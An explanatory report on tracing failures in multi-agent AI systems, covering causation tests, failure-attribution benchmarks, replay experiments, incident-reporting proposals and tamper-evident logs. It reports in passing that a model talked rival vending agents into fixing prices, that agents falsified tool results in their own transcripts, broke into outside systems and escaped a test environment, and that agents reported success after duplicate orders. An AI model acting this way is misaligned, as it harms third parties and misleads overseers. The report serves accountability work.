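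The staff had records of what each program did, but they had to infer its strategy. For example, most of the high-speed firms' purchases added to bets on rising prices rather than offsetting earlier sales, so the firms were not just balancing their books. The data also left out dealers' trades with their customers and the related markets in swaps and options.

Most accounts placed the start of the trouble in the futures market, but in early 2016 JPMorgan analysts argued that it began in the cash market, according to ThinkAdvisor's *JPMorgan has new theory about what really caused the flash rally* (2016). The order is hard to establish because the two markets were responding to each other within about five milliseconds.

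Investigators named different causes for the crash of May 6, 2010, when US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the staffs of the US futures and securities regulators (the CFTC and the SEC), puts most weight on one firm's automated sale of 75,000 futures contracts. In 2015, US prosecutors and the CFTC accused Navinder Sarao, a London trader, of contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not start the fall but made it worse. These accounts are compatible if the crash needed several causes at once, but they don't establish whether it would have happened if any one of them had been absent.

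### The "but for" test

Courts often begin with a simple test of causation: would the harm have happened but for the conduct in question? In the double order, firm A ended up with 1,000 units it didn't need. Changing one thing at a time gives these results, if everyone else behaves as before:

| Change | Units bought |
|---|---|
| Tool provider T reports the true stock of 540 | 0 |
| A's agent does not resend the order | 500 |
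| Supplier S recognizes the repeat | 500 |
| Router R is out of service | 0, because A's agent can't reach its model |

By this test, all four companies caused at least half of the loss. R forwarded valid requests and did nothing that contributed to the mistake, yet it passes the test as clearly as T, whose figure was wrong. The test identifies conditions that were necessary for the loss, and an interaction has many. The replay calculation described at the beginning had the same problem when it assigned the same effect to A's agent and S's agent.

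The "but for" test leads to the opposite error when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. Suppose S also ran a service that monitored A's stock and reminded A's agent to reorder, and that S's figures were out of date too. If either T's answer or S's reminder would have led to the first order, correcting only one of them would not have prevented it. By the test, neither error caused the order, which is absurd. The attack on Hugging Face raised this problem on a larger scale, because if any one agent had been removed, others could have taken its place.

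*Causation in Tort Law* (Wright, 1985) defends a broader test, under which a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm. T's wrong figure and A's reorder rule form one such set, and S's reminder and A's rule form another, so both errors count as causes. This solves the second problem but not the first, because R's service also belongs to both sets.

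Neither test specifies what should replace the conduct the investigator removes. If A's agent had not resent the order after thirty seconds, it might have called a person, waited a minute and then resent it, or ordered from another supplier. The other side may also react to the change. If S had rejected the second order as a duplicate, A's agent could have taken the rejection to mean that the purchase had failed and bought 500 units elsewhere, so A would still have had 1,000 units too many.

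Alternative outcomes are easy to calculate in the booksellers' case, because both rules were fixed, but not for August 2007. If the first fund had sold more slowly, other funds might have kept their positions, or one of them might have needed cash and started the same sequence a day later.

An investigator can more usefully ask which changes would have prevented the harm across many plausible reactions by the other party. A maximum price in either bookseller's program would have ended the spiral whatever the other seller did. An idempotency key would have prevented the double order, provided A's software reused the key. The answers help investigators decide what to fix, but they don't settle who should pay for the harm.

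### Comparing AI agents with trading programs

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists destabilizing dynamics, including feedback loops, among seven risk factors for AI agents and uses the 2010 crash as an example. Comparing AI agents to trading programs is reasonable in some respects, but the two differ in ways that affect an investigation.

#### Shared models

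Supposedly independent agents, like the investment funds in 2007, may share the same tools. Many of those funds built their portfolios with risk models from a few suppliers, and Khandani and Lo thought this would almost certainly give them positions in common. Many companies' agents likewise run on models from a few developers. Even different models tend to make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one public leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If there were four options and the models picked wrong ones independently at random, they would agree a third of the time.

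If ten purchasing agents from different companies misread the same notice and all order from the same supplier, an investigator could suspect that the agents coordinated when they only shared a weakness. The companies' logs would look much the same in both cases. To tell the two apart, the investigator would need to know which model each agent used and whether the agents had exchanged messages.

#### Language as a channel

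The booksellers' programs influenced each other only through their prices, but agents can influence each other through anything they write, and small differences in wording may matter. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer let pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in a simulated market. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level, and seemingly harmless changes to their instructions affected how much higher they were. Someone who had only the prices could not have recovered those instructions the way Eisen recovered the booksellers' multipliers.

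Text can also make an investigation easier because agents' messages can explain their actions, while an order book doesn't explain why high-speed trading firms acted. In early 2026 Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in simulated businesses, reported on a simulation in which several models ran competing vending machines. Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its three rivals to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. The sellers could have reached identical prices by copying each other, but their messages showed an agreement.

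The order in which messages arrive may matter as much as their content. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market simulated by Microsoft researchers, where customers' agents bought from businesses' agents. The buying agents preferred the first offer so strongly that speed gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as quality did. An investigator who had every offer but not the order in which they arrived could easily misunderstand why a customer's agent chose a poor one.

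#### Varying outputs

Eisen could test his explanation because the same input always gave the same price. A language model may respond differently to the same input. If A's agent duplicated slow orders 56% of the time, as the frontier models did in Li's experiments, an investigator who changed something irrelevant and replayed the run once would have a 44% chance of seeing the duplicate disappear. A "but for" test on agents therefore needs repeated replays, as Sardianos and colleagues propose, and it can show only how much the change affects the probability of harm.

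The other agents make an incident even harder to replay. If A's agent words its second message slightly differently in a replay, S's agent may respond differently too, and after a few exchanges the replay may have little in common with the incident. Feeding S's recorded replies to A's agent keeps the replay closer to the incident but removes the interaction that the investigator wanted to study.

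#### Objections to the comparison

The main objection is that most agents aren't connected the way traders are. All the funds in 2007 traded in the same market, so one fund's sales could hurt another that had never dealt with it. A's mistaken order, by contrast, affects A, S and perhaps the next customer waiting for the part. Reid and colleagues also found that companies have so far rarely connected their agents to other companies' agents. A failure could plausibly spread between companies that have never dealt with each other where many agents respond to the same prices, compete for limited stock or read shared data.

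Agents also leave people more time to intervene, because a language model may take seconds for a step that a trading program completes in a fraction of a millisecond. The extra time helps only if someone is watching. Each round of the booksellers' repricing took about a day, and the price still passed $20 million before anyone corrected it.

A language model's common sense can catch an absurd result only if the model sees one. An agent asked to price a textbook might well refuse to charge $1.7 million, whereas neither bookseller's program could refuse. But an order for 500 units looks normal, and the agents in Li's experiments usually reported success even after a duplicate.

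The experiments are weak evidence about real markets because their designers chose the agents, the instructions and the rules of trade, and the agents risked no real money. The experiments show that these effects can occur, and in which direction, but the effects may differ in size at companies that set spending limits and have people review large orders.

In one respect, the comparison makes agents look easier to investigate than they are. Regulators could get records of the 2014 event from a few central trading platforms, with names and precise times for every order. No platform holds such records for A, R, T and S. Their case is closer to that of the two booksellers, since both involve few participants and a simple misunderstanding. But Eisen could see both sides of the booksellers' exchange on a public web page, and there is no such page for A, R, T and S.

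## Experiments in finding the agent that caused a failure

Even if firm A, router R, tool provider T and supplier S combined all their records of the double order, someone would still have to work out which agent's action caused it. Researchers have tested how well people and language models do this, using logs of failed runs in which all the agents belonged to one system. Those logs give an investigator a far more complete record than any of the four companies would have.

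### The Who&When benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known of these tests, Who&When. It contains 184 logs from 127 multi-agent systems that failed to answer questions requiring several steps of research. An algorithm built 126 of the systems, each for one question, and these contributed one log each, of at most ten steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system, and have up to 130 steps. Human experts labeled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log.

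Zhang and colleagues then had the model GPT-4o find the same two things in three ways. It read the whole log at once, or it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it saw, or it repeatedly chose the half of the log that contained the mistake. These are averages over both groups of logs, with and without the correct answer to the question:

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
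| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

A model that reads the whole log can compare the agents, but it has trouble locating one step in a long one. In the longest logs, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps.

### What counts as a decisive error

Let τ be a failed run and τ′ the same run with step t corrected. Zhang and colleagues call the error at step t *decisive* if

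Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0,

where Z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. If several errors qualify, they choose the earliest. This is a "but for" test with a rule for breaking ties.

Under the definition, the steps before t stay the same, but the later steps are adjusted "to ensure correctness". Suppose one agent makes a mistake at step 3 and another makes an unrelated one at step 7, and either mistake alone would ruin the answer. Correcting step 3 counts as turning failure into success only because step 7 is corrected too. In a real rerun, the second agent might make its mistake again. The experts didn't run any corrected versions, so each label is their judgment of what would have happened.

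Under the definition, T is to blame for the double order because its outdated stock figure is the earliest error. This holds even if the investigator only wants to know why there were two orders instead of one, which the figure doesn't explain.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different definition. They look for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable, but if a later agent had the job of catching a mistake, they blame the agent that missed it. By this rule, S's agent is responsible if its job included rejecting duplicates. Otherwise, A's agent is probably responsible because it sent the second order. The log alone may not show whose job it was to reject duplicates.

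Both definitions require a single agent, which doesn't suit every failure. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) sort failures into 14 types. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), their work shows that poor coordination and flaws in a system's design do as much harm as individual models' errors. But finding one of these types in a failed run doesn't show that it caused the failure. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out that Cemri and colleagues also often found failures to verify work in runs that succeeded.

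### How far experts agree

Three experts spent about 84 hours labeling Who&When. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first labels and settled these by discussion, so the final labels don't show that uncertainty.

Chen and colleagues measured how well their annotators agreed before any discussion, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The annotators scored 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step. This agreement is respectable, but a competent person may also have given some of the model answers marked wrong.

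In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked as many steps as they liked in 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by only one. In one example, an expert faulted an agent for not searching the web first, while another considered it acceptable to start by writing code. The disagreement is somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because they exclude steps that nobody marked and because a strict expert marks more steps than a lenient one.

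In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are. When they compared the models' rankings of likely steps with the experts', the best model scored 0.79 out of 1 on the short logs and 0.44 on the long ones. Random rankings scored 0.31 and 0.13. The best model's score on the long logs is much better than chance, but it hardly shows that the earlier difficulties came from the scoring alone.

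### The best results of 2026

*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, August 2026) reported the highest step accuracy yet on Who&When's short logs. One agent turns the log into a graph. Each node summarizes a piece of work, and an arrow shows where a later piece took something faulty from an earlier one. A second agent follows the arrows backward from a suspicious node. It moves the blame to an earlier node only if it can confirm in the original log that the error came from there.

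*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) describes a similar method, CHIEF, which uses a fixed hierarchy of causes. AgenTracer takes another approach: its developers trained a small model on runs that they had replayed with changes, so that they knew which change mattered. In a fourth method, RAFFLES, one model proposes an answer and others check it. Bakish and colleagues compare these results, all without access to the correct answer:

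| Method | Model | Step, short logs | Agent, short logs | Step, long logs | Agent, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence graph | Claude Opus 5 | 55.2% | 71.2% | 29.3% | 63.8% |
| RAFFLES | Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.6% | Not reported | 22.4% | Not reported |
| CHIEF | DeepSeek V3.2 | 45.6% | 68.8% | 29.3% | 72.4% |
| AgenTracer | Trained Qwen3-8B | 37.3% | 63.7% | 20.7% | 63.8% |
| Whole log at once | Claude Opus 5 | 46.4% | 67.2% | 22.4% | 50.0% |

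Most of the progress since 2025 seems to come from better models. On the short logs, GPT-4o found 13.5% of the steps by reading the whole log without being given the answer, and Opus 5 found 46.4%. The graph added another nine points. The graph method got 69 of 125 logs right and RAFFLES got 65 of 126, a difference that could easily be chance.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that the position of the labeled step can also distort scores on such benchmarks. A method that has learned where the labeled step usually occurs would score well without analyzing the failure.

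### Replaying a run with one step changed

Replay tests a suspected cause directly instead of comparing it with a label. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used 62 failed runs by agents working in the simulated back office of an online retailer. Another model read each run, chose one step and proposed a different action. The researchers restored the simulation to the moment before that step, carried out the new action and let the original agent continue. They did this five times for each run. They also replayed the agent's own action five times and subtracted its success rate from that of the new action.

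An agent may succeed on a second try without any help, so as a control, the researchers restarted runs at random steps and changed nothing. The agents succeeded in 27.7% of these runs. Grok 4.7, the best of the 13 diagnosing models, raised the success rate 51.3 percentage points above the control, but no difference between any two models was statistically reliable.

In one run, the agent had sent a customer a missing or incomplete email about compensation. The diagnosing models proposed several repairs, including these:

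| Change | Successes with it | Successes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Send a better email at step 43 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Look up a certain order at step 34 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Change a refund at step 42 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Seven models proposed emails that worked every time. Two others proposed the lookup nine steps earlier, which also seems to have helped. Both repairs may be genuine, so the run may have no single decisive step.

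Five replays are too few to be sure about the lookup. If it made no difference, all three successes would still fall on its side by chance 8.3% of the time. For the email, the figure is 2.4%. Canale and Soulis can tolerate this uncertainty because they average over 62 runs, but an investigator has only one incident.

#### How many replays are enough

Suppose an investigator suspects that the double order happened because A's instructions didn't mention timeouts. A's agent avoids the double order in 40% of replays with the original instructions, and in 80% with an added sentence telling it to call a person. The investigator doesn't know these rates and has to estimate them.

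With five replays of each version, the added sentence would appear useless or harmful about one time in seven. A standard approximation gives the number needed per version:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For 40% and 80%,

n ≈ 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.16) / 0.16 ≈ 20.

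| Success with the original instructions | Success with the added sentence | Replays of each version |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 20 |
| 40% | 60% | 94 |
| 40% | 50% | 384 |

Testing for a cause with a large effect takes relatively few runs. But a failure that arises from an interaction often has several causes that each change the odds of failure slightly, and testing each of them could take hundreds of runs.

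Rare failures are even harder to investigate by replay. Canale and Soulis began with 124 clean failures, but only 62 recurred reliably enough for their test. If A's agent had duplicated the order in one run out of a hundred, nearly every replay would succeed with or without the change.

#### Restoring the same situation

The calculation also assumes that every replay starts from the same state as the incident. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this assumption in a simulation where tools failed at random and a fixed program acted as the agent instead of a language model. They saved copies of 24 states and continued the run from each copy. Each copy matched the original state in every recorded detail, and continuations from the same copy agreed with one another. However, the continuations differed from the original run for 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and for 20 when tools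 failed 20% of the time.

The saved copies had left out the simulation's position in its sequence of random numbers, so different tool calls failed in the replays. Restoring that position removed every difference. None of the differences changed the final result, and the test doesn't show how a language model would have reacted to them. But it shows why an investigator should compare a replay with the original record, not just with other replays. In the double order, A could save its own software's state, but it couldn't restore the load on S's server that made the first confirmation late.

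*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) samples many alternatives for one step and measures how the range of outcomes shifts, so it doesn't need an exact copy. Its developer has so far validated it only on constructed examples.

### Hiding part of the record

No published experiment appears to have split a log between companies and given the investigator only one company's share. Chen and colleagues came closest. They collected complete traces of 220 failures and then hid some of the fields from the model that analyzed them:

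| What the model could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Everything except the agents' settings and the system's design | 57% | 23% |
| Everything except what each agent received | 56% | 19% |
| Only what each agent produced | 54% | 17% |

Letting the model rerun parts of the system raised step accuracy from 30% to 33%. Chen and colleagues also examined Who&When, whose logs contain only the agents' outputs, and judged that developers could not reliably find the cause in at least 21% of its cases.

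Zhu and Pu (2026) constructed failures with a known origin for *TelemetrySuffBench*. In each failure, one component chose a wrong reference, such as an outdated version label, which much later led a correctly working tool to update the wrong record. Five models found the origin in 34% to 97% of cases when they had full records. The models were also given only a conservative set of fields that fit OpenTelemetry's general conventions, although OpenTelemetry can record more. They still noticed almost every failure but found the origin in at most 0.5% of cases. In about 99% of their answers, they named the visible symptom instead.

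Removing only the content of the decisions reduced every model's score to zero. Zhu and Pu also created pairs of failures with different origins but identical remaining records. The correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient, which the instructions allowed the models to say. In the more detailed of these records, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max still named one origin every time, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 12.5%. Telling the models to rule out alternatives first helped three of the five, but not DeepSeek or Qwen.

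If the records were split between companies, the missing information would differ from what was missing in these experiments. Company A would have its own agent's full record but only the messages from Company S's agent. If the mistake was in A's instructions, A might find it almost as easily as it would with both records. But a model that read only A's record might well blame A's agent even if the mistake was S's, because it could examine only the decisions of A's agent.

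### Missing records or several causes

Missing records probably limit investigations of incidents between companies more than the models' ability does. The best models in Zhu and Pu's experiments found the origin of nearly every failure when the record contained the decision that caused it, and of none when it didn't. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes attribution as nearly saturated on the single-agent runs in Who&When Pro, a successor benchmark whose makers planted one error in each run. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, but these results suggest that current models can usually find a single cause if someone recorded it.

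Natural failures remain hard to trace even with complete records. Zhu and Pu gave their five models the traces from Chen and colleagues, with long inputs shortened, and the models found 10% to 24% of the decisive steps. Disagreement about what counts as the cause probably explains some of the errors, and the length of the logs explains others. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) used 50 logs with a median length of 286,000 tokens. Making Claude Opus 4.8 continue its search raised its score from 0.47 to 0.61 out of 1 without any new evidence.

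Once the companies had pooled their records, the larger obstacle to naming one agent would be that the failure had several causes. That does less harm than a missing record, because the investigator can name more than one agent. A report on the double order could list T's old figure, A's silence about timeouts and S's missing key, and each company could fix its own part. But if S had kept no record of what its agent saw, the report couldn't establish whether the agent had recognized the repeated order.

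## Proposals for sharing evidence after an incident

Even a complete record is of little use to investigators if its owner won't share it. So far, companies have mostly decided for themselves what to disclose and when. Manifold Security, which sells AI security products, collected 59 public incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents did harm that their operators had not intended. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% named the exact model and version.

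### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On August 4, 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), to which companies would report agent incidents in confidence. NVIDIA had launched the alliance, which has more than 120 members, about a week earlier. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other members wrote the draft, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Anyone can comment on it in the alliance's public GitHub repository.

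SAFE would be open to deployers, AI developers, cloud and tool providers, researchers and operators of critical infrastructure, so firm A, router R, tool provider T and supplier S could all join. Government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers". Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* lists the events that members would have to report:

- An AI system accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorization.
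- It breaches confidential information.
- It keeps probing a production system after its operator suspects that this is unauthorized.
- Certain near misses occur.

A model's belief that it was in a simulation would not excuse its operator from reporting. The double order probably wouldn't qualify for reporting, though, because A's agent was allowed to order from S and neither company lost confidential information. SAFE is a security proposal, and many interaction failures involve no breach of security.

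Axios and Cybersecurity Dive give these deadlines from the draft:

| Deadline | What the member must do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organizations |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a "credible" data exposure |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a first, confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Report on repairs |

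Members would also have to preserve nine categories of evidence, including prompts, traces, tool calls, agent identities, permissions and human approvals (TinyFish, 2026). Justin Boitano, an NVIDIA vice president, told Axios that the software around the model is the agent's "flight recorder". The comparison somewhat overstates the software's reliability, because pilots can't rewrite a flight recorder, whereas OpenAI's agents falsified some tool results in their own transcripts. Each organization's software also records only its own side of a transaction.

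SAFE is still a proposal. The Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, listed it as a current request for comments when the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation on September 2. The Stack noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the alliance. If they stay out, SAFE could receive the victim's evidence from an incident like the Hugging Face attack but not the evidence that explains the attack.

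### METR's plan for independent investigations

METR, which later examined OpenAI's transcripts, published its own proposal in July 2026. Under this proposal, AI companies would systematically log misbehavior by agents and investigate the most serious cases in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the access that independent investigators would need. They should be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts or environments, and interview staff. They should also be able to search the training data with AI classifiers, for example to count similar incidents during training. Ideally, they could have a model retrained without part of the data to see whether its behavior changes.

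| | SAFE | METR's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who provides evidence | Any member, including victims and tool providers | The AI company whose agents misbehaved |
| Main question | Which safeguards failed, and do the same failures recur? | What drove the behavior, and did training cause it? |
| Time needed | Four business days for a first report | Weeks or months, with narrower inquiries first |

The two proposals would work well together, because SAFE could find related incidents and METR's investigators could explain them. In the August inquiry at OpenAI, the researchers had only part of the access that METR wants, since they couldn't run the research model or examine its training.

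### Which would have connected Hugging Face and OpenAI sooner

With SAFE, OpenAI and Hugging Face would have learned sooner that OpenAI's agents were involved, though probably by only a few days. The investigation METR proposes starts once a company knows that its own agents were involved, and OpenAI didn't know this until July 20. Better logging of misbehavior might have led OpenAI to take its June warnings more seriously, but METR's proposal includes no way for Hugging Face to compare its evidence with OpenAI's.

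Suppose OpenAI and Hugging Face had both belonged to SAFE, and Hugging Face had recognized the intrusion on Monday, July 13. Hugging Face's first report would have been due on Friday, July 17, three days before the companies made the connection. A confidential report could have included the hostname of OpenAI's server, if Hugging Face had found it by then. OpenAI would have recognized the name, or SAFE's staff could have matched it to an earlier report from OpenAI.

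It is uncertain whether OpenAI would have had to make that earlier report. On July 5, it had discovered that someone had taken administrator rights on the server. Because the server was OpenAI's own, the company would have had to report this only if it counted as a near miss. Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that not every near miss should require a formal report. This is reasonable, since many trivial reports would hide the important ones. In this case, though, a report that seemed minor in early July would have been the most useful one a week later.

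The proposed deadlines would have made a much bigger difference in Australia. OpenAI had documented the Medicare intrusion by August 12, so a report to SAFE would have been due by August 18, more than three weeks before the agency heard from OpenAI. In October, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, promised to alert affected organizations in Singapore once the company was confident that an incident had occurred, but he did not commit to a deadline, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*.

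Participants in a shared exchange could also recognize that several reports describe one incident. Irregular, the contractor whose test environment Anthropic's models had escaped, says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that all later disclosures by its customers concerned the issue one customer had announced on July 30. Irregular waited to publish this until all those customers had commented. In a confidential exchange, it could have pointed out the connection without preempting them.

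### A hash chain with three entries

When companies share evidence after an incident, someone has time to change it first. A company can prevent this without revealing its records by committing to them in advance with a *hash*, the kind of digest that signed web requests use.

In a *hash chain*, each hash also covers the one before it:

```
h1 = H(entry 1)
h2 = H(h1 + entry 2)
h3 = H(h2 + entry 3)
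```

Suppose T gave A the outdated stock figure of 40 and later wants to make its log show 540. The hashes below are invented and shortened:

| Entry in T's log | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 09:58, another customer, answer 75 | 3fa1 | 3fa1 |
| 2. 10:00, firm A, answer 40 (edited to 540) | 91c7 | d20e |
| 3. 10:03, another customer, answer 12 | 6be4 | 07a9 |

If T changes only the text of entry 2, that entry no longer matches its hash. T can then recalculate the second and third hashes to make the log look consistent. But if T had sent 6be4 to A that morning, A could show that the log had changed. A chain that never leaves T's computers protects against outsiders who can't alter the hashes, but not against T.

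### Proving that one entry was there

To check entry 2 against the last hash, A would need entry 3 as well, which concerns another customer. In a longer log, it would need every later entry. A *Merkle tree* avoids this by combining hashes in pairs until a single one, the root, remains:

```
                root = H(N12 + N34)
               /                   \
      N12 = H(L1 + L2)      N34 = H(L3 + L4)
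        /        \            /        \
       L1        L2          L3        L4
```

L1 to L4 are the hashes of four log entries. If T has already given A the root, T can later prove that entry 2 was in the log by sending A the entry, L1 and N34. A hashes the entry to get L2, combines it with L1 to get N12, and combines that with N34. If the result equals the root, the entry was in the log when T calculated the root. This is called an *inclusion proof*. A learns nothing about the other entries, provided T added a random number to each before hashing it, as is also necessary for digests of short orders.

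The proof stays small as the log grows. For a log of about a million entries, T needs to send only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at the usual 32 bytes per hash.

### Signed receipts

T could still leave A's query out of the log. To make this harder, both ends of a call can exchange signed receipts. When A sends S a signed order, S immediately returns a signed receipt containing the order's hash and arrival time. When S later sends its confirmation, A returns a receipt for that. Each company then holds evidence that the other can't alter, so S could not delete the first order without contradicting A's copy of the receipt.

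Receipts might also have prevented the double order, because S's software could have acknowledged the order within a second. Knowing that the order had arrived, A's agent would have had a good reason to wait.

Whoever owes the last receipt can still withhold it. If A receives S's confirmation but sends no receipt, S can't prove that the confirmation arrived.

### The SCITT architecture

Two companies that distrust each other may want an outsider to hold their commitments. The IETF's SCITT architecture (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) describes such a service. Its designers had software supply chains in mind, but it works for other signed statements too. S could use it like this:

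1. Every hour, S calculates the root of its log and signs a statement containing it.
2. A *transparency service* checks the signature and its own rules for accepting statements, then adds the statement to a log that only allows additions.
3. The service returns a signed receipt with an inclusion proof for its log.
4. After a dispute, S gives the investigator the two orders, their inclusion proofs, the hourly statement and the receipt.

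The investigator can check all of this without seeing S's other orders. The service learns only that S kept a log, whereas the neutral collector modeled on the routing archives would learn more. S can still alter an entry before the next hourly statement, so shorter intervals give better protection. The service could also show different logs to different people, but auditors can detect this by comparing the roots they receive.

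### Entries that were false from the start

All these methods reveal later changes to an entry, but they can't detect one that was false from the start, like the false tool-call records in OpenAI's transcripts. They also can't help if T never logs a query and A keeps no receipt, because then no record exists to hash.

TRACE, a specification the Linux Foundation took on in August 2026, is meant to provide hardware-attested evidence about running agents. However, even approved software can record false information it receives.

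A hash doesn't replace the record either. If S deletes a transcript after thirty days, the transcript's hash proves that S once had it, but not what was in it.

### Objections to sharing

Some records contain trade secrets, such as S's lowest price or a developer's training methods. Their owners can keep these records and disclose only what an incident requires. Ezell and colleagues advise keeping records longer during an investigation, which makes this possible, and inclusion proofs let S show A's two orders without revealing its other sales. But the most useful evidence, such as the agent's reasoning about a price, may be the most sensitive. S would be more likely to show this to a neutral expert who reports only the findings.

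Such an expert must be able to protect the material. METR (2026) disclosed that a tool on its public website had accidentally allowed queries that could reach unpublished evaluation data. The database was supposed to exclude data on sensitive models but contained some. An outside researcher found the flaw, and METR took the interface offline. An exchange holding evidence from a hundred companies would be a more attractive target, especially if that evidence included working credentials. A safer design would leave the records with their owners, give the custodian only hashes, and collect the text for specific investigations.

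Transcripts may also contain customers' personal data. Investigators can remove it before publication and state what they removed, as Wijk and colleagues did for the material that OpenAI redacted from their report. Readers have to trust that statement, but investigators could strengthen it by publishing the root of a Merkle tree over the full report's paragraphs. A court could later order them to disclose one redacted paragraph and check that it was in the original report.

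Storage cost is a weaker objection for a company like A. If its agents complete a million runs a year and each run leaves 100 kilobytes of text, the year's transcripts take up 100 gigabytes. Storing them costs $2 a month at a typical cloud price of two cents per gigabyte a month. At the same price, storing the 50 petabytes in OpenAI's review would cost $1 million a month, but searching them costs that much in two days.

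Attackers can learn from reports which methods work. SAFE could delay the details until companies have fixed the problem, but a company might then claim that embarrassing details are dangerous to delay their publication. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, proposes keeping reports confidential and publishing the lessons by default. Exceptions should expire, and the company involved should not decide on them alone.

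#### Why pilots report and companies may not

Legal exposure is the hardest objection to answer. The alliance cites NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model, but SAFE lacks the protections that give pilots good reason to use that system. NASA can't punish pilots and removes their names, and the aviation regulator waives fines for inadvertent violations reported within ten days. NVIDIA's deputy security chief told Axios there had been "very little pushback", but his company helped write the draft, and the two developers with the most incidents to report haven't joined.

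Copying the aviation rules would not solve the problem. According to TinyFish, those rules exclude accidents, so similar rules for AI might protect a company that reported a failed intrusion but not one whose agents had broken into Hugging Face. Removing names would also do little for a company that has to notify its victim, because the victim would then know whom to sue. A reader commenting on Accascina's article doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after the incidents of 2026.

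Governments could instead require reports. Australia plans to make AI companies report such incidents to the affected organization and the country's signals intelligence agency, according to ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026). In the United States, the October guidance from NIST and two security agencies also calls for notifying the government, but its ten practices are voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

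A legal duty to report would cover companies that stay out of SAFE, but it may not produce detailed reports. Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of Mitiga, argues that rules such as the US securities regulator's four-day deadline encourage companies to share the minimum. SAFE sets a similar deadline for its first report. Requiring a short notice to the victim, followed by a fuller confidential report with some legal protection, would reduce this conflict between speed and detail. The notice should contain whatever the victim can search for in its own logs, such as times, network addresses and account names.
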